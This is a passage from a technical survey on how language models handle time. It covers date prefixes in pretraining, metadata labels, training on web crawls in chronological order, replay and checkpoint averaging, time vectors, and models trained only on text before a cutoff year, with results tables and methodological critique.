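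|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No year | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Year in front | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

Adding the year improved the scores in every column, but only slightly. Training on relevant text mattered far more. A T5 model trained on Wikipedia instead of the news scored only 17.8 on TempLAMA for 2010 to 2018, even after practising the same kind of question. The benefit of adding the year grew with model size. Over all years of TempLAMA, it was −0.2 points for the smallest T5, 1.6 for the main one and 2.1 for one with 11 billion parameters.

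The yearly models did better than the undated model on answers that stayed valid for less than five years, and worse on answers that lasted longer. Averaging over the years would produce this pattern, because other answers outnumber a short-lived one in the undated text. The model trained with the year before each text fell between the two on both kinds of question and did best overall.

An important weakness of the comparison is that the dated model received the year both in training and with each test question, while the undated model never received it. Some of the 1.5-point gain on TempLAMA may therefore come from the dated question alone, as with the office-holders that Hossain and colleagues tested. A fairer test would also give the undated model the year. Dhingra and colleagues did fine-tune both models on another set of 410,000 questions about dated facts, where the main model got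 5.1% of answers exactly right with dated training and 4.7% without. The largest model got 5.8% with dated training and 5.7% without.

### Later years and new text

Models stay in use after their training data ends, so it also matters how they handle years they haven't seen. None of the models could predict facts that changed after 2018. The dated model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it was better at carrying forward facts that had stayed the same. Its perplexity on the news also rose slightly less, by 2.3 (from 11.3 to 13.6) compared with 2.7 for the undated model. The yearly models' perplexity rose much more, from 13.6 to 23.3, because only the 2018 model was available for the new articles and it had trained on a ninth of the data.

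Dhingra and colleagues then tested confidence by taking questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and moving the year forward, one year at a time, to 2029. A well-calibrated model should become less confident in an answer that tends to change. The dated model's confidence fell faster for questions with several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for those with only one, and this difference was larger than in the undated model. The dated model had apparently learned something about how quickly different facts go out of date.

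Adding dates helped most clearly when the models were updated. The researchers continued training both models on a mixture of articles from 2019 and older ones. The undated model improved on 2019 but got worse on earlier years. The dated model lost almost nothing on those years as long as new articles made up no more than 60% of the mixture. With equal shares of new and old articles, after 10,000 steps it matched a dated model retrained for 300,000 steps on all the data. A plausible reason is that a new fact with "year: 2019" in front of it does not conflict with the old fact, which the model learned with a different year.

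### When a date has something to add

A synthetic experiment in *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, October 2026) helps clarify when a date is useful. Zhao and Zhu invented 25,000 people whose universities, employers and cities change between 2000 and 2024, and wrote 1,000 short records about each. They trained small models from scratch on these records, with or without a phrase such as "In 2010," at the start of each. A model trained on shuffled records with the year could answer questions about any of the tested years, even before it had finished its first pass through the data.

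They also derived how much the year can lower the training loss. For a fact such as "this person's employer", with value V and year Y, the largest possible saving is

lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with it = I(V; Y | fact),

the mutual information between value and year, meaning how much the year reveals about the value once one knows which fact is in question. The saving is zero for a birthday, which never changes. It is also close to zero if the model sees a person's records in order, because neighbouring records nearly always agree. In shuffled text, contradictory records can appear side by side, and the year is what separates them.

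In the invented Hornets corpus, the uncertainty about the coach's name is 1.03 bits without a date, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Adding the date removes slightly more than half of this uncertainty. The other 0.47 bits remain because one page in ten names the previous coach. The year helps little in predicting most words on a web page, such as those in a crème brûlée recipe, so even a large gain on dated facts could be almost invisible in a model's average loss.

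Zhao and Zhu's main subject was the cost of updates. They measured how many steps of fine-tuning a model needed before a corrected value became more probable than the old one. For shuffled training, the typical numbers were:

| Parameters | No dates | Half of the records dated | All records dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 88 | 75 | 73 |
| 350 million | 116 | 94 | 90 |
| 682 million | 118 | 100 | 87.5 |

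Dates reduced the cost by 17 to 26%, which agrees with the finding about T5. However, the correction contained a year only when the training records did, so the columns with and without dates measure slightly different tasks.

### Predicting the date instead of reading it

A developer can also hide the date and have the model predict it from the text. *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models* introduces TempoBERT, which is based on BERT, an older Google model that fills in hidden words. TempoBERT puts one extra token for the time period in front of each sentence. During training the token is sometimes visible, to help the model predict the other words, and sometimes hidden, so that the model has to predict it from them.

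How often the date token was hidden during training had a large effect on accuracy. When assigning New York Times sentences to one of four decades, a model never trained to predict the token got 32% right, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. Hiding the token as often as any other word gave 49.5%, and the final model, trained with it hidden far more often, reached 52.7%. With 40 individual years to choose from, accuracy was only 9.2%, still well above the 2.5% expected from guessing.

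The same ability can show that a word's meaning has changed. If a model can easily tell whether sentences containing a word are old or new, people have probably begun to use that word differently. On posts by Liverpool football fans from 2011 to 2013 and from 2017, scores based on this idea had a correlation of 0.64 with the fans' own ratings of how much each word had changed, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method.

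*BiTimeBERT* (Wang, Jatowt and colleagues, 2023) continued BERT's pretraining without a date before each text. It used 1.8 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and trained the model to predict the month in which an article appeared and to fill in hidden time expressions such as "last December". After fine-tuning, the model gave the right month for 31% of articles it had not seen, compared with 8% for a BERT that had trained on the same articles in the usual way. Each task helped by itself, but the combination worked best. The gain was much smaller on The Times of London from 1785 to 2009, where the model gave the right year for 19% of articles and the ordinary BERT for 15%.

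BiTimeBERT learns which wording belongs to which date, but it can't answer for a chosen year, such as 1995, because its input has no place for a date. The newspaper models in *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* can both guess the year of a passage and adjust their wording to a year they are given. In a sentence about the British monarch with the pronoun before "Majesty" hidden, one of them filled in "her" for 1860, when Victoria was on the throne, and "his" for 1810, when George III was.

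### What web addresses do for training

Most recent work on labels in pretraining has used a page's address, which every crawled page has. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the finished model would also work without it. The training loss excluded the label. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained without the domains averaged 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The method therefore saved a third of the data, although the researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

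Replacing each site's domain with a fixed random string gave the same average of 56.7%. The label therefore seems to help by showing the model which documents belong together. A date also groups documents, so a test of date labels would need a similar control, such as a model trained with an arbitrary code in place of each year. Comparing the two models would show whether any benefit came from knowing the order of the years or just from the grouping.

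Later studies found that many labels do not help. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. With each page's full URL placed before its text, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the two performed nearly equally well. Quality scores and labels for topic and format did not speed up training. Leaving out the labels at the end of training also did not reproduce its earlier success, perhaps because the data and the testing software were different.

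*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, traced the failures to coarse labels. Finer quality scores and freely worded topic labels sped up training, whereas labels with three quality levels or 576 combinations of topic and format had made no difference. By that standard, a year would be a very coarse label and an exact day a fine one.

None of these three studies tested dates. The full web addresses of news articles must have included some by accident, but the experiments did not measure their effect separately. The tests would also have missed most of the benefit of dates, since they measure common sense and general knowledge, not facts such as who held an office in a given year. Developers have begun to use labels when training large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting a line with the content type, language, domain and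 source before each pretraining text, but does not mention a date.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a controlled test of date labels in web-scale pretraining. The evidence for date conditioning on real text therefore comes mainly from models from 2021 to 2023, and newer results on labels support it only by analogy.

### A clock outside the text

A small study from 2026 tried to supply the time as numbers instead of words. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, wanted a model to learn, for example, that an invented user preferred Boston until a certain moment and Seattle afterwards, and then to answer correctly for any time from the question and a clock reading alone. They stored the facts in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, on a frozen Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The clock comes from *ChronoState* (2026),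 an earlier system that gave a model the seconds elapsed since some event. In the new version, 31 numbers represent the time, and the system uses them to scale and shift the activations h in almost every layer:

h′ = h + α × (γ × h + β),

where γ and β depend on the clock and α is a learned strength.

In the first results, which covered 100 changed facts, the model gave the new value a higher probability in 95% of cases for times after the change, and the old value a higher probability in 99% of cases for times before it. But the model had trained on these times, and an extra code for the order of the facts may have helped. With that code held constant, changing the clock still shifted the odds between the two values by a factor of about 2.8 on average.

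That response was not enough to produce correct answers. The main test asked about each of 62 changed facts twice, once before the change and once after it, each time seven days after the relevant fact was written. The researchers had excluded ages close to seven days from training. The model did not get both answers right for any of the 62 facts. Another variant of the model, which stored each value separately and had to select one, found the right attribute in 73% of cases but the right attribute and version together in only 22%.

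The original model did far better with dated records in its prompt. It got 59 of the 62 pairs right with the full history and all 62 with four retrieved records. However, software had first removed every record dated after the time in question, so the model only had to find the latest one left. Without this filter, the dates were of limited use to this small model. In an earlier comparison, the filter raised the share of correct pairs from 25% to 89% with the full history and from 9% to 88% with retrieved records.

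The failure is weak evidence about date conditioning in pretraining. The adapter's input never included when a fact was written, so the adapter had to infer this from examples, while a date prefix labels the text and the question in the same way. The study is more useful as a warning to evaluators that a model can react to a date without choosing the answer that was valid on that date.

### Wrong dates

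Only a minority of web pages have a reliable publication date, so a developer might be tempted to use the crawl date for all of them. The Hornets example shows why that would achieve little. The crawl from the end of 2024 contains 140 of the invented pages, of which 80 date from Borrego's time, 40 from Clifford's and 20 from Lee's. Given the label "2024", a model that matched these frequencies would name Borrego with a probability of

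(80 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1) / 140 = 0.54

and Lee with one of 0.13. Those are exactly the values for undated training without duplicates. The label would teach the model what was online in 2024, including everything that was already out of date.

Models can also let a crawl date outweigh the content of a text. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, one labelled as collected on the day the question was about and the other on the day after. Swapping the two dates without changing the text lowered the share of answers that matched the later version by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models. Telling the models to ignore collection dates did not remove the effect, though two models available only through an API were much less sensitive. These dates were in the prompt, so the experiment does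 not show what wrong dates do in training.

Adding dates only to pages with a reliable publication date would avoid the worst errors. In Zhao and Zhu's experiment, dating a random half of the records gave 59 to 87% of the reduction in update steps that came from dating all of them. On the web, however, most of the dated pages would be news, so a model might learn to associate dates with journalism and learn little about when forum posts or manuals were written.

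### A date for every question

A model that has always trained with a label may depend on it. When Gao and colleagues kept the web domain in place throughout training and then tested without it, the average score fell to 50.3%, more than five points below ordinary training. Their solution was to leave the label out for the last tenth of training, but with dates this would again teach the model the mixture of answers from all years. Dated training also does not teach a model which year to assume when a question gives none. Zhao and Zhu's models trained on shuffled text with dates answered well when a question stated a year, but they were not also highly accurate on undated questions, which called for the latest value.

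A chatbot's software can supply the date, as many applications already do, but the date has to be correct. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the standard prompt format of Llama 3.1 inserts 26 July 2024 unless the calling program provides another date. A model with strong date conditioning would then answer as if it were July 2024.

When a model is in use, the current date is always later than any date in its training data. T5 handled 2019 and 2020 after training on labels up to 2018, perhaps because it read the year as ordinary text and could relate it to earlier years. TempoBERT uses a separate token for each period, so a token for a new period would have no learned meaning. Nobody has shown how far beyond the training data a written date remains useful. To interpret an undated old letter, someone has to guess its date, and TempoBERT's score of 9% for predicting single years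 suggests that one sentence is rarely enough to do so.

### Old pages and lasting facts

Much old text is still correct, such as a physics lesson from 2012, but a model that has seen an explanation only with early dates could become less likely to give it for a later date. The yearly T5 models are an extreme example of this problem, because each lost accuracy on the years it had not trained on. A single model with dates in its input can share what it learns between years, and its better scores on unchanged facts from 2019 and 2020 suggest that it does.

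The dated model becomes less reliable at telling lasting facts from changeable ones as the date in the question moves further past its training data. Dhingra and colleagues wrote 86 questions about the future and sorted them by how often the answer should change, from often (the location of the NBA All-Star Game) to never (the location of the Space Needle in Seattle). The model was rightly most uncertain about the answers that change often. Its uncertainty about lasting facts stayed almost flat until 2022, four years after its data ended, then rose even though those answers should stay the same. The set of questions is small, but the result suggests that unfamiliar dates were starting to make the model less certain about all kinds of facts.

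## Training on web crawls in chronological order

A crawl date is a poor label for a page, but developers can also use it to order the training data. Fabre and colleagues trained a model on Common Crawl snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order. It was much more accurate about recent coaches, prize-winners and office-holders than a model trained on shuffled snapshots, but somewhat less accurate about older facts.

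### One design, two orders

Both models have the same 6-billion-parameter design and trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of text in 24 European languages. The chronological model trained on five snapshots from each year, about 315 billion tokens a year, and the researchers kept a checkpoint for each of the eight years. A model performs better after a final phase in which the learning rate falls, so they gave every checkpoint its own "cooldown" of 30,000 steps, about 126 billion tokens. The 2021 checkpoint therefore works like a finished model whose data ends in 2021.

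The shuffled model used only snapshots from 2020 to 2024, because the researchers had trained it before the project began. If its training data was split equally across those five years, it processed about 500 billion tokens from each.

The two models ended up level in general ability. *Sequential Helium 6B*, the model card from Kyutai, the French lab that released them, gives both an average of 77.0 on OLMES, a collection of ten standard tests. The chronological model scored higher on the exam questions of MMLU (59.2 against 56.9) and lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (78.9 against 81.2). The chronological model was behind for the first half of training and caught up in the final third.

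### Questions whose answers change

To test what models know about facts at particular dates, Fabre and colleagues built KairosQA from 17 million dated statements in Wikidata. They selected facts that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, then kept only the fifth of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views. This left 7,167 subject-relation pairs, such as the Charlotte Hornets and their head coach. Language models wrote the questions and flagged faulty ones, and people checked the corrections. Most questions are about sport. Among those for 2024, 38% ask which team an athlete played for, 15% ask for a head coach, and 22% are about awards.

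Every question includes a year, and the wrong options come mainly from neighbouring years. In one question, the correct answer is the beetle *Typhaeus typhoeus*, the "insect of the year" for 2024. The other options are the winners of 2022, 2023 and 2025 and a beetle that won in none of these years. Someone who knows the four winners but not their years can rule out only the last option.

The model doesn't pick a letter. Its choice is the option with the highest probability after adjusting for length:

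choice = the option a with the highest value of log p(a | question) / number of characters in a.

In a second version of the test, the model writes its own answer, which is scored by F1. The two versions can give different results. In the paper's illustration, a model ranks Charles Lee first among four possible Hornets coaches for 2024 but writes "Steve Clifford" when it has to answer without the options.

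### Where each model knows most

Each chronological checkpoint did best on the year just before its data ended. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 but did little better than guessing on 2024, although its data included that year. More training did not help, as the pattern of its results across years was nearly the same from the shortest run to the longest.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to four-option questions, where guessing would get about 25%. The last two columns show the results of attempts to restore older knowledge by averaging checkpoints.

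| Year in the question | Final chronological model | Average, equal weights | Average, weights doubling each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1 | 29.7 | 32.3 |
| 2019 | 33.2 | 29.0 | 32.3 |
| 2020 | 32.4 | 26.9 | 31.7 |
| 2021 | 33.8 | 25.3 | 32.2 |
| 2022 | 35.2 | 25.2 | 33.8 |
| 2023 | 38.2 | 24.4 | 35.2 |
| 2024 | 38.6 | 24.6 | 33.5 |
| 2025 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 29.6 |

With more than 6,000 questions per year, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The final model scored highest on 2024, but its scores for the last three years are too close to rank. The gap between 2024 (13.6 points above guessing) and 2020 (7.4 points above) is too large to be sampling error.

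A peak slightly before the end makes sense, because people keep writing about a year's events after the year ends. The 2025 crawls contain a full year of text about 2024's winners and coaches, but only the first reports about many of 2025's.

Fabre and colleagues also tested open models from other developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Olmo 3 7B and three sizes of Qwen3. Like the shuffled model, all of them did worse as the questions became more recent. Llama's low score for 2024 is expected because its data ends in December 2023, but the decline began before the models' cutoffs. Larger models in a family scored higher on every year but showed the same pattern across years. On questions about 2023 onwards, the chronological model beat even the open models with more than twice its parameters. On TAQA, which Zhao and colleagues had used to show a similar lag, all the scores were too low to distinguish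 the models.

The scores are still modest, and training in chronological order does not make up for a fact's rarity. When the final model wrote its own answers for 2024, its F1 was about 40% for the most popular tenth of subjects and only 10 to 15% for the less popular half.

### Two repairs that failed

The price of fresh knowledge is, as Fabre and colleagues put it in a summary for general readers, that the model forgets "some older history". They tried to recover it by averaging the parameters θ of the yearly checkpoints:

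θ_average = Σ wₖθₖ / Σ wₖ.

No average of the checkpoints beat the final model on questions about any year, even 2018. When each checkpoint had twice the weight of the one before, the final one made up half of the average, but the score for 2025 still fell by almost nine points. With equal weights, the scores from 2021 onwards were close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers describe the merged model's performance as an average of its components, but these scores look worse than that. The 2022 checkpoint did best on questions about 2021, and the final model got 33.8% of them right, so an average of their performances should not be close to 25%. Combining the parameters apparently damaged knowledge that the separate checkpoints had.

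The other repair was replay, which means training on old text again. For the final 30,000 steps, Fabre and colleagues mixed pages from 2025 with an equal amount of text from 2020. Recall of older facts improved slightly, but only on multiple-choice questions, and the model did worse on questions about 2021 to 2025. Changing the proportions improved results for either older or newer facts but worsened them for the other.

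This was a narrow test of replay, because the old text came from a single year and appeared only at the very end of training. The researchers had also filtered it for educational content, which probably removed much of the sports news that KairosQA covers.

### How much is due to order

The two runs differ in more than order, because the chronological model also had data from 2018, 2019 and 2025. Fabre and colleagues argue that the two early years gave it no advantage, because older snapshots produce weaker models. The 2025 data is a more serious problem. A model can learn about 2024 from pages from 2025, so the final model's lead on 2024 overstates the effect of order.

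The earlier checkpoints are better evidence. The 2024 checkpoint was trained on no pages from 2025 and on less text overall than the finished shuffled model. It still did best on 2023, three years later than the shuffled model's last peak. A larger amount of recent text cannot explain this either, because the shuffled run probably included more tokens from 2023 and 2024.

Snapshot quality also varies. When the researchers repeated the cooldown of the 2021 checkpoint with pages from 2024, its OLMES score rose from 71.7 to 73.2. Better data therefore explains at least part of the chronological model's late recovery in general ability. It is less likely to explain the KairosQA results, because better data should help with all years, but the chronological model's advantage is concentrated in recent ones.

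It is unclear whether the whole sequence matters or just its end. Every checkpoint's cooldown used the newest pages, and the replay experiment showed that changing the text in this phase alone shifts the balance between years. The 2021 checkpoint that finished on 2024 pages could have helped settle the question, but Fabre and colleagues report only its general score. If it could also name the coaches of 2024 correctly, a developer could shuffle most of the corpus and save the newest snapshots for last. A run in reverse order, from 2025 to 2018, would be another useful control, because that model should do best on the oldest years if order is the cause.

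### Why crawl order helps despite old pages

Sorting pages by crawl date does not sort them by creation date. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) estimate that no earlier crawl had visited roughly 30 to 40% of the addresses in snapshots from 2024 and 2025. The rest were repeat visits, so a model that ends on the 2024 crawl trains on many pages from Borrego's time while it is learning about Lee.

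Chronological order can still help because pages about Lee occur only in the newest crawl. Suppose there are five yearly crawls of equal size, from 2020 to 2024, that 35% of the last one is new, and that nine in ten of its new pages about the Hornets' coach name Lee. Lee is then named in 0.35 × 0.9 = 32% of that crawl's pages about the coach, but in only 6% of such pages across all five crawls. Shuffling mixes the five crawls together, whereas a model trained in chronological order finishes on the last one. If it adapted completely to that crawl, it would give Lee five times the probability that a model trained on the shuffled data would.

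In this example, Borrego would still be ahead, with 0.41, if the old pages had the same mix of coaches as the invented corpus. But repeat visits also pick up changes to pages that keep the same address, such as a team's website or a Wikipedia article, so the newest copy names Lee where earlier copies named Clifford or Borrego. If about one in ten of the revisited pages had such an update, Lee would tie with Borrego. In shuffled training, any outdated copy of a page is as likely to come last as the current one.

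Crawlers' repeat visits to the same pages probably also limit forgetting, because they cause unplanned replay of old text. Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational pages crawled after the models' cutoffs. Five of the six improved on questions about news from after the cutoff, and five improved on questions about older news. The researchers attribute the improvement on older news mainly to the old pages in the new crawls.

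Those averages don't show that, across all their training runs, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. In OLMo 2 7B, for example, 26% of the true-or-false answers about older news changed from wrong to right and 9% changed from right to wrong. Some of these changes must be lucky or unlucky guesses, which are common when there are only two options, so the figures overstate both learning and forgetting.

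### Updating a model month by month

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting over a longer sequence of 114 monthly snapshots, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated them on each later month in turn. The longer runs used 440 billion tokens in total, but only about 3 billion per update.

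They built replay into every update. If an update in month t has a budget of B tokens and α is the share of new text, the model receives

αB tokens from month t and (1 − α)B / (t − 1) tokens from each earlier month.

With α = 1/2, half of the tokens always come from the newest month. By the 101st month, each of the 100 earlier months supplies 0.5% of the tokens.

The table compares the models' perplexity on held-out web pages with that of a single model trained on all months together. Lower is better. "Current month" is the average over all updates, each tested on the month it had just added, and "earlier months" covers all months before that.

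| Method | Total tokens | Earlier months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | +8.5% | −1.1% |
| Half old text | 440 billion | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Half old text, smaller steps over time | 440 billion | −0.2% | +1.6% |
| New model from scratch every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.3% | +3.8% |

Updating on new text alone gave the best results for the current month but caused by far the most forgetting. Replay, which mixes older text into each update, prevented nearly all of the forgetting but made results on new text slightly worse. When replay was combined with a learning rate that fell from one update to the next, the model did as well on old pages as regularly retrained models and better on new pages, with 2.6 times less computation.

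Replay worked much better here than it did for Fabre and colleagues. Li and colleagues used it throughout training and drew on every earlier month. But they also measured how well the model predicts general wording, which is easier to preserve than facts that change. A model can predict the general wording of 2016 and 2024 equally well, whereas a question about the Hornets' coach has different answers for those years, and replaying old pages strengthens the old answer.

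The results for particular subjects fit this explanation. Combining replay with smaller steps raised perplexity on current documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, from 0.2% below the reference model's to 7.3% above it. The same combination lowered perplexity on answers from a mathematics forum, where old text stays useful, from 3.0% above the reference model's to 1.9% below it. A developer would therefore want different amounts of replay for different kinds of text.

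Li and colleagues also found that models were often best at predicting the names in a given month's Wikipedia after training on crawls from several years later, even without replay. Facts evidently keep appearing in new crawls long after they become true, which is another reason the order of crawls is only a rough guide to the order of events. Li and colleagues suggest adding timestamps to the training documents as a next step.

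### Time vectors

Training on one period moves a model's parameters in a particular direction. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of Google's T5 on text from single years or months and subtracted the original parameters:

τ_t = θ_t − θ_pretrained.

The difference τ_t is called a time vector. Vectors for neighbouring periods were more similar than vectors for distant ones. When two years' vectors were less similar, a model tuned on text from one year was worse at predicting news from the other.

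Mixing the vectors for two years improved results on the years between them. On news from 2013 to 2015, the 2012 model had an average perplexity of 13.92 and the 2016 model 13.84. An equal mixture of the two lowered this to 13.77, while models tuned on the right year reached 13.65. On classifying political affiliation, mixing raised the score for the years in between from about 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.83 for the right year's model.

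Averaging the vectors of all years failed, much as averaging did for Fabre and colleagues' yearly Kyutai checkpoints. In the smallest T5, the average had a perplexity of 34.70 on news, slightly worse than the best single-year model (34.45) and much worse than one model trained on all the years shuffled together (29.17). The Kyutai checkpoints were harder to average, because they had hundreds of billions of tokens of training between them, while Nylund and colleagues' copies of T5 started from the same parameters and were only fine-tuned.

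Nylund and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on months in order. On political affiliation, its score for each year peaked when training reached the end of that year, then fell. On news, its perplexity kept falling for every year, including earlier ones. Whether chronological training causes forgetting therefore depends on the task.

A time vector represents how tuning on a whole period's text changed a model, including the effects of the text's style and subject matter. Models tuned on a single month also did relatively well on the same month in other years, presumably because news has seasonal topics. A vector for December 2014 might make a model more likely to mention Christmas, but it doesn't contain a list of what was true that month.

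### Recent answers without dates

Training in chronological order makes a model favour recent answers, but it does not attach dates to facts. Suppose a model trains on a page that names James Borrego as coach of the Charlotte Hornets and later on one that names Charles Lee, and neither page mentions a year. If asked who coaches the team, with no date given, the model is more likely to name Lee because it trained on that page more recently. To connect Borrego with 2019, it still needs text that links him to that year.

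The final Kyutai model learned some of these connections, since it scored above chance for every year, even with options from neighbouring years. Its higher scores for recent years are harder to interpret. Lee coached the Hornets in both 2024 and 2025, so a model that always chose the newest name would get both questions right without using the year. Fabre and colleagues describe their model's knowledge as more "temporally precise", but they do not report which years its wrong answers came from. If most came from later years, the gain would largely reflect a tendency to choose new names. Questions limited to facts that changed between 2024 and 2025 would test this better.

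Zhao and Zhu isolated the effect of order by training shuffled and chronological models on exactly the same records from their invented biographies. The chronological models correctly answered questions about the latest employers and cities but did poorly on earlier years, even when every record began with its year. Neighbouring records about a person rarely differ in chronological training, so using the year could reduce prediction loss by at most 0.01 bits per record, compared with 0.69 bits after shuffling. Chronological training therefore gave little reward for learning what the year meant.

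The researchers confirmed this by taking questions about past years and replacing some of the models' activations with those from the same questions about 2024. In the shuffled model, the year strongly affected the answer starting at the first layer, but in the chronological model its effect built up slowly and stayed weak.

These models forgot more completely than Kyutai's, probably because the invented corpus has no old pages that later crawls pick up again. Its records are ordered by the dates of the facts themselves, an order no web crawl provides. The forgetting was useful for learning corrected or new facts, which took the chronological models 27 to 58% fewer training steps than the shuffled ones.

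Zhao and Zhu then trained a model on shuffled older records, followed by the most recent records in chronological order. It was the only one of their models that did well on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. Because the older records were shuffled, the model benefited from learning the years in them, and the ordered records at the end determined which answer it gave by default.

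If a chronologically trained model kept a trace like Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training-order axis, the trace might show the crawl year in which a name was most common. Fabre and colleagues did not look for one, but they released yearly checkpoints that others could use to do so.

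## Models trained only on text from before a date

A yearly checkpoint from chronological training has never processed a page from a later crawl, and no prompt can give a finished model this property. Several groups have trained models specifically to have such a cutoff, mostly for research on markets or history. These models can still be exposed to later text through misdated documents or the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

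### Twelve models for twelve years

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each model processed about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, taken from pages crawled no later than its cutoff year. The crawl date works much better as a cutoff than as a label for when a text was written, because a cutoff needs only an upper bound on that date.

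Fine-tuning could undo this care. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions with a ready-made set of questions and good answers. People or chatbots wrote those answers recently, and later knowledge in them can be hard to find and filter out. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes another family of yearly models called ChronoGPT, states the condition formally. For a text r, let each of the two values below be 1 if the text was in that stage's data and 0 if it was not:

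seen(r) = max( pretraining(r), instruction tuning(r) ).

The cutoff holds only if seen(r) is 0 for every later text.

Yan and colleagues therefore built a separate instruction set for each year, called DatedInstruct, from that year's own web pages. A small Qwen model rated pages from 1 to 10 and rejected unsuitable ones, such as lists of products. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, turned the selected pages into questions and answers under a strict rule about words:

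words in the question and answer ⊆ words on the page ∪ a fixed list of function words.

The function words are conjunctions, pronouns and similar connectives. A script discarded every pair that broke the rule, which left about 60,000 pairs per year.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the pairs contain no information from outside the source page. The rule doesn't quite guarantee that, because it restricts which words DeepSeek can use but not what it can claim with them. A 2015 article about the coming US election might contain the words "Trump", "won" and "election", and DeepSeek could combine them into a correct statement about the result. DeepSeek also chose the questions, and its knowledge of what later became important could have influenced them. Such leaks should still be much rarer than in freely written answers.

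### What DatedGPT can do and what it knows

On seven standard tests, the instruction-tuned DatedGPT models averaged between 39.4% for the 2013 cutoff and 41.8% for the 2024 cutoff. SmolLM, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters whose training text was not restricted by date, averaged 41.1%. The 2024 model's lead over SmolLM comes from one instruction-following test, on which it scored 35.3% and SmolLM scored 15.5%. Without that test, SmolLM averages 45.4% and the 2024 model 42.9%. On MMLU's four-option exam questions, DatedGPT did no better than guessing.

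Yan and colleagues checked for leakage by applying Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method to company headlines from each quarter. The 2020 model's perplexity began to rise around the end of its data and kept rising, and the other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. This is good evidence that the web text was filtered correctly. But they tested the models before instruction tuning, so the test could not detect a leak from DatedInstruct.

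The yearly models can also help estimate how much knowledge of later events inflates the results of a financial backtest. Yan and colleagues had them classify 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. In one version, the model for the previous year classified each headline. In the other, the 2024 model classified all of them, including headlines from 2014. An increase of one standard deviation in the signal from the first version went with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), compared with 33.0 basis points for the second.

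They then put both signals, s_early and s_2024, into one regression:

return = β₁ × s_early + β₂ × (s_2024 − s_early) + effects of company and date + error.

The second term was worth 26.4 basis points, which they interpret too strongly as the premium from later knowledge. Rearranging the equation shows that β₂ is the weight of the 2024 model's judgement once the earlier model's judgement is known. A second imperfect model's judgement of the same headline would usually add information even without knowledge of the future. Replacing the 2024 model with another early one would show how much it adds. The simple difference of 4.7 basis points is a more cautious estimate, although the 2024 model's slightly greater ability may account for some of it.

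Models with a real cutoff also provide a baseline for testing other models. *Reading or Remembering?* gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random strong quarter above a random weak one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, though it could not have known the growth in any of them. Evidently, a model can reach such a score through learned associations between dates and outcomes. A modern model therefore has to beat a model with a cutoff, not just chance, before its accuracy counts as memory.

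### Switching off the later experts

DatedGPT needs a complete new model for every cutoff. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, divided the work into reusable parts. They sorted 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu by crawl date into six two-year windows, from 2013–14 to 2023–24, and trained a separate model of 480 million parameters on each. When a question comes with a date, the system switches off every one of these "experts" whose window ends after that date, and mixes the predictions of the rest:

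p(next token) = Σₖ wₖ × pₖ(next token).

The sum runs over the experts that are still on, and their weights wₖ add up to 1. In the simplest version, all the weights are equal. In another, a small network called a router sets them according to the text. A third version, CoAdapt, trains the router together with the experts, and each document updates only one expert, the one for its period.

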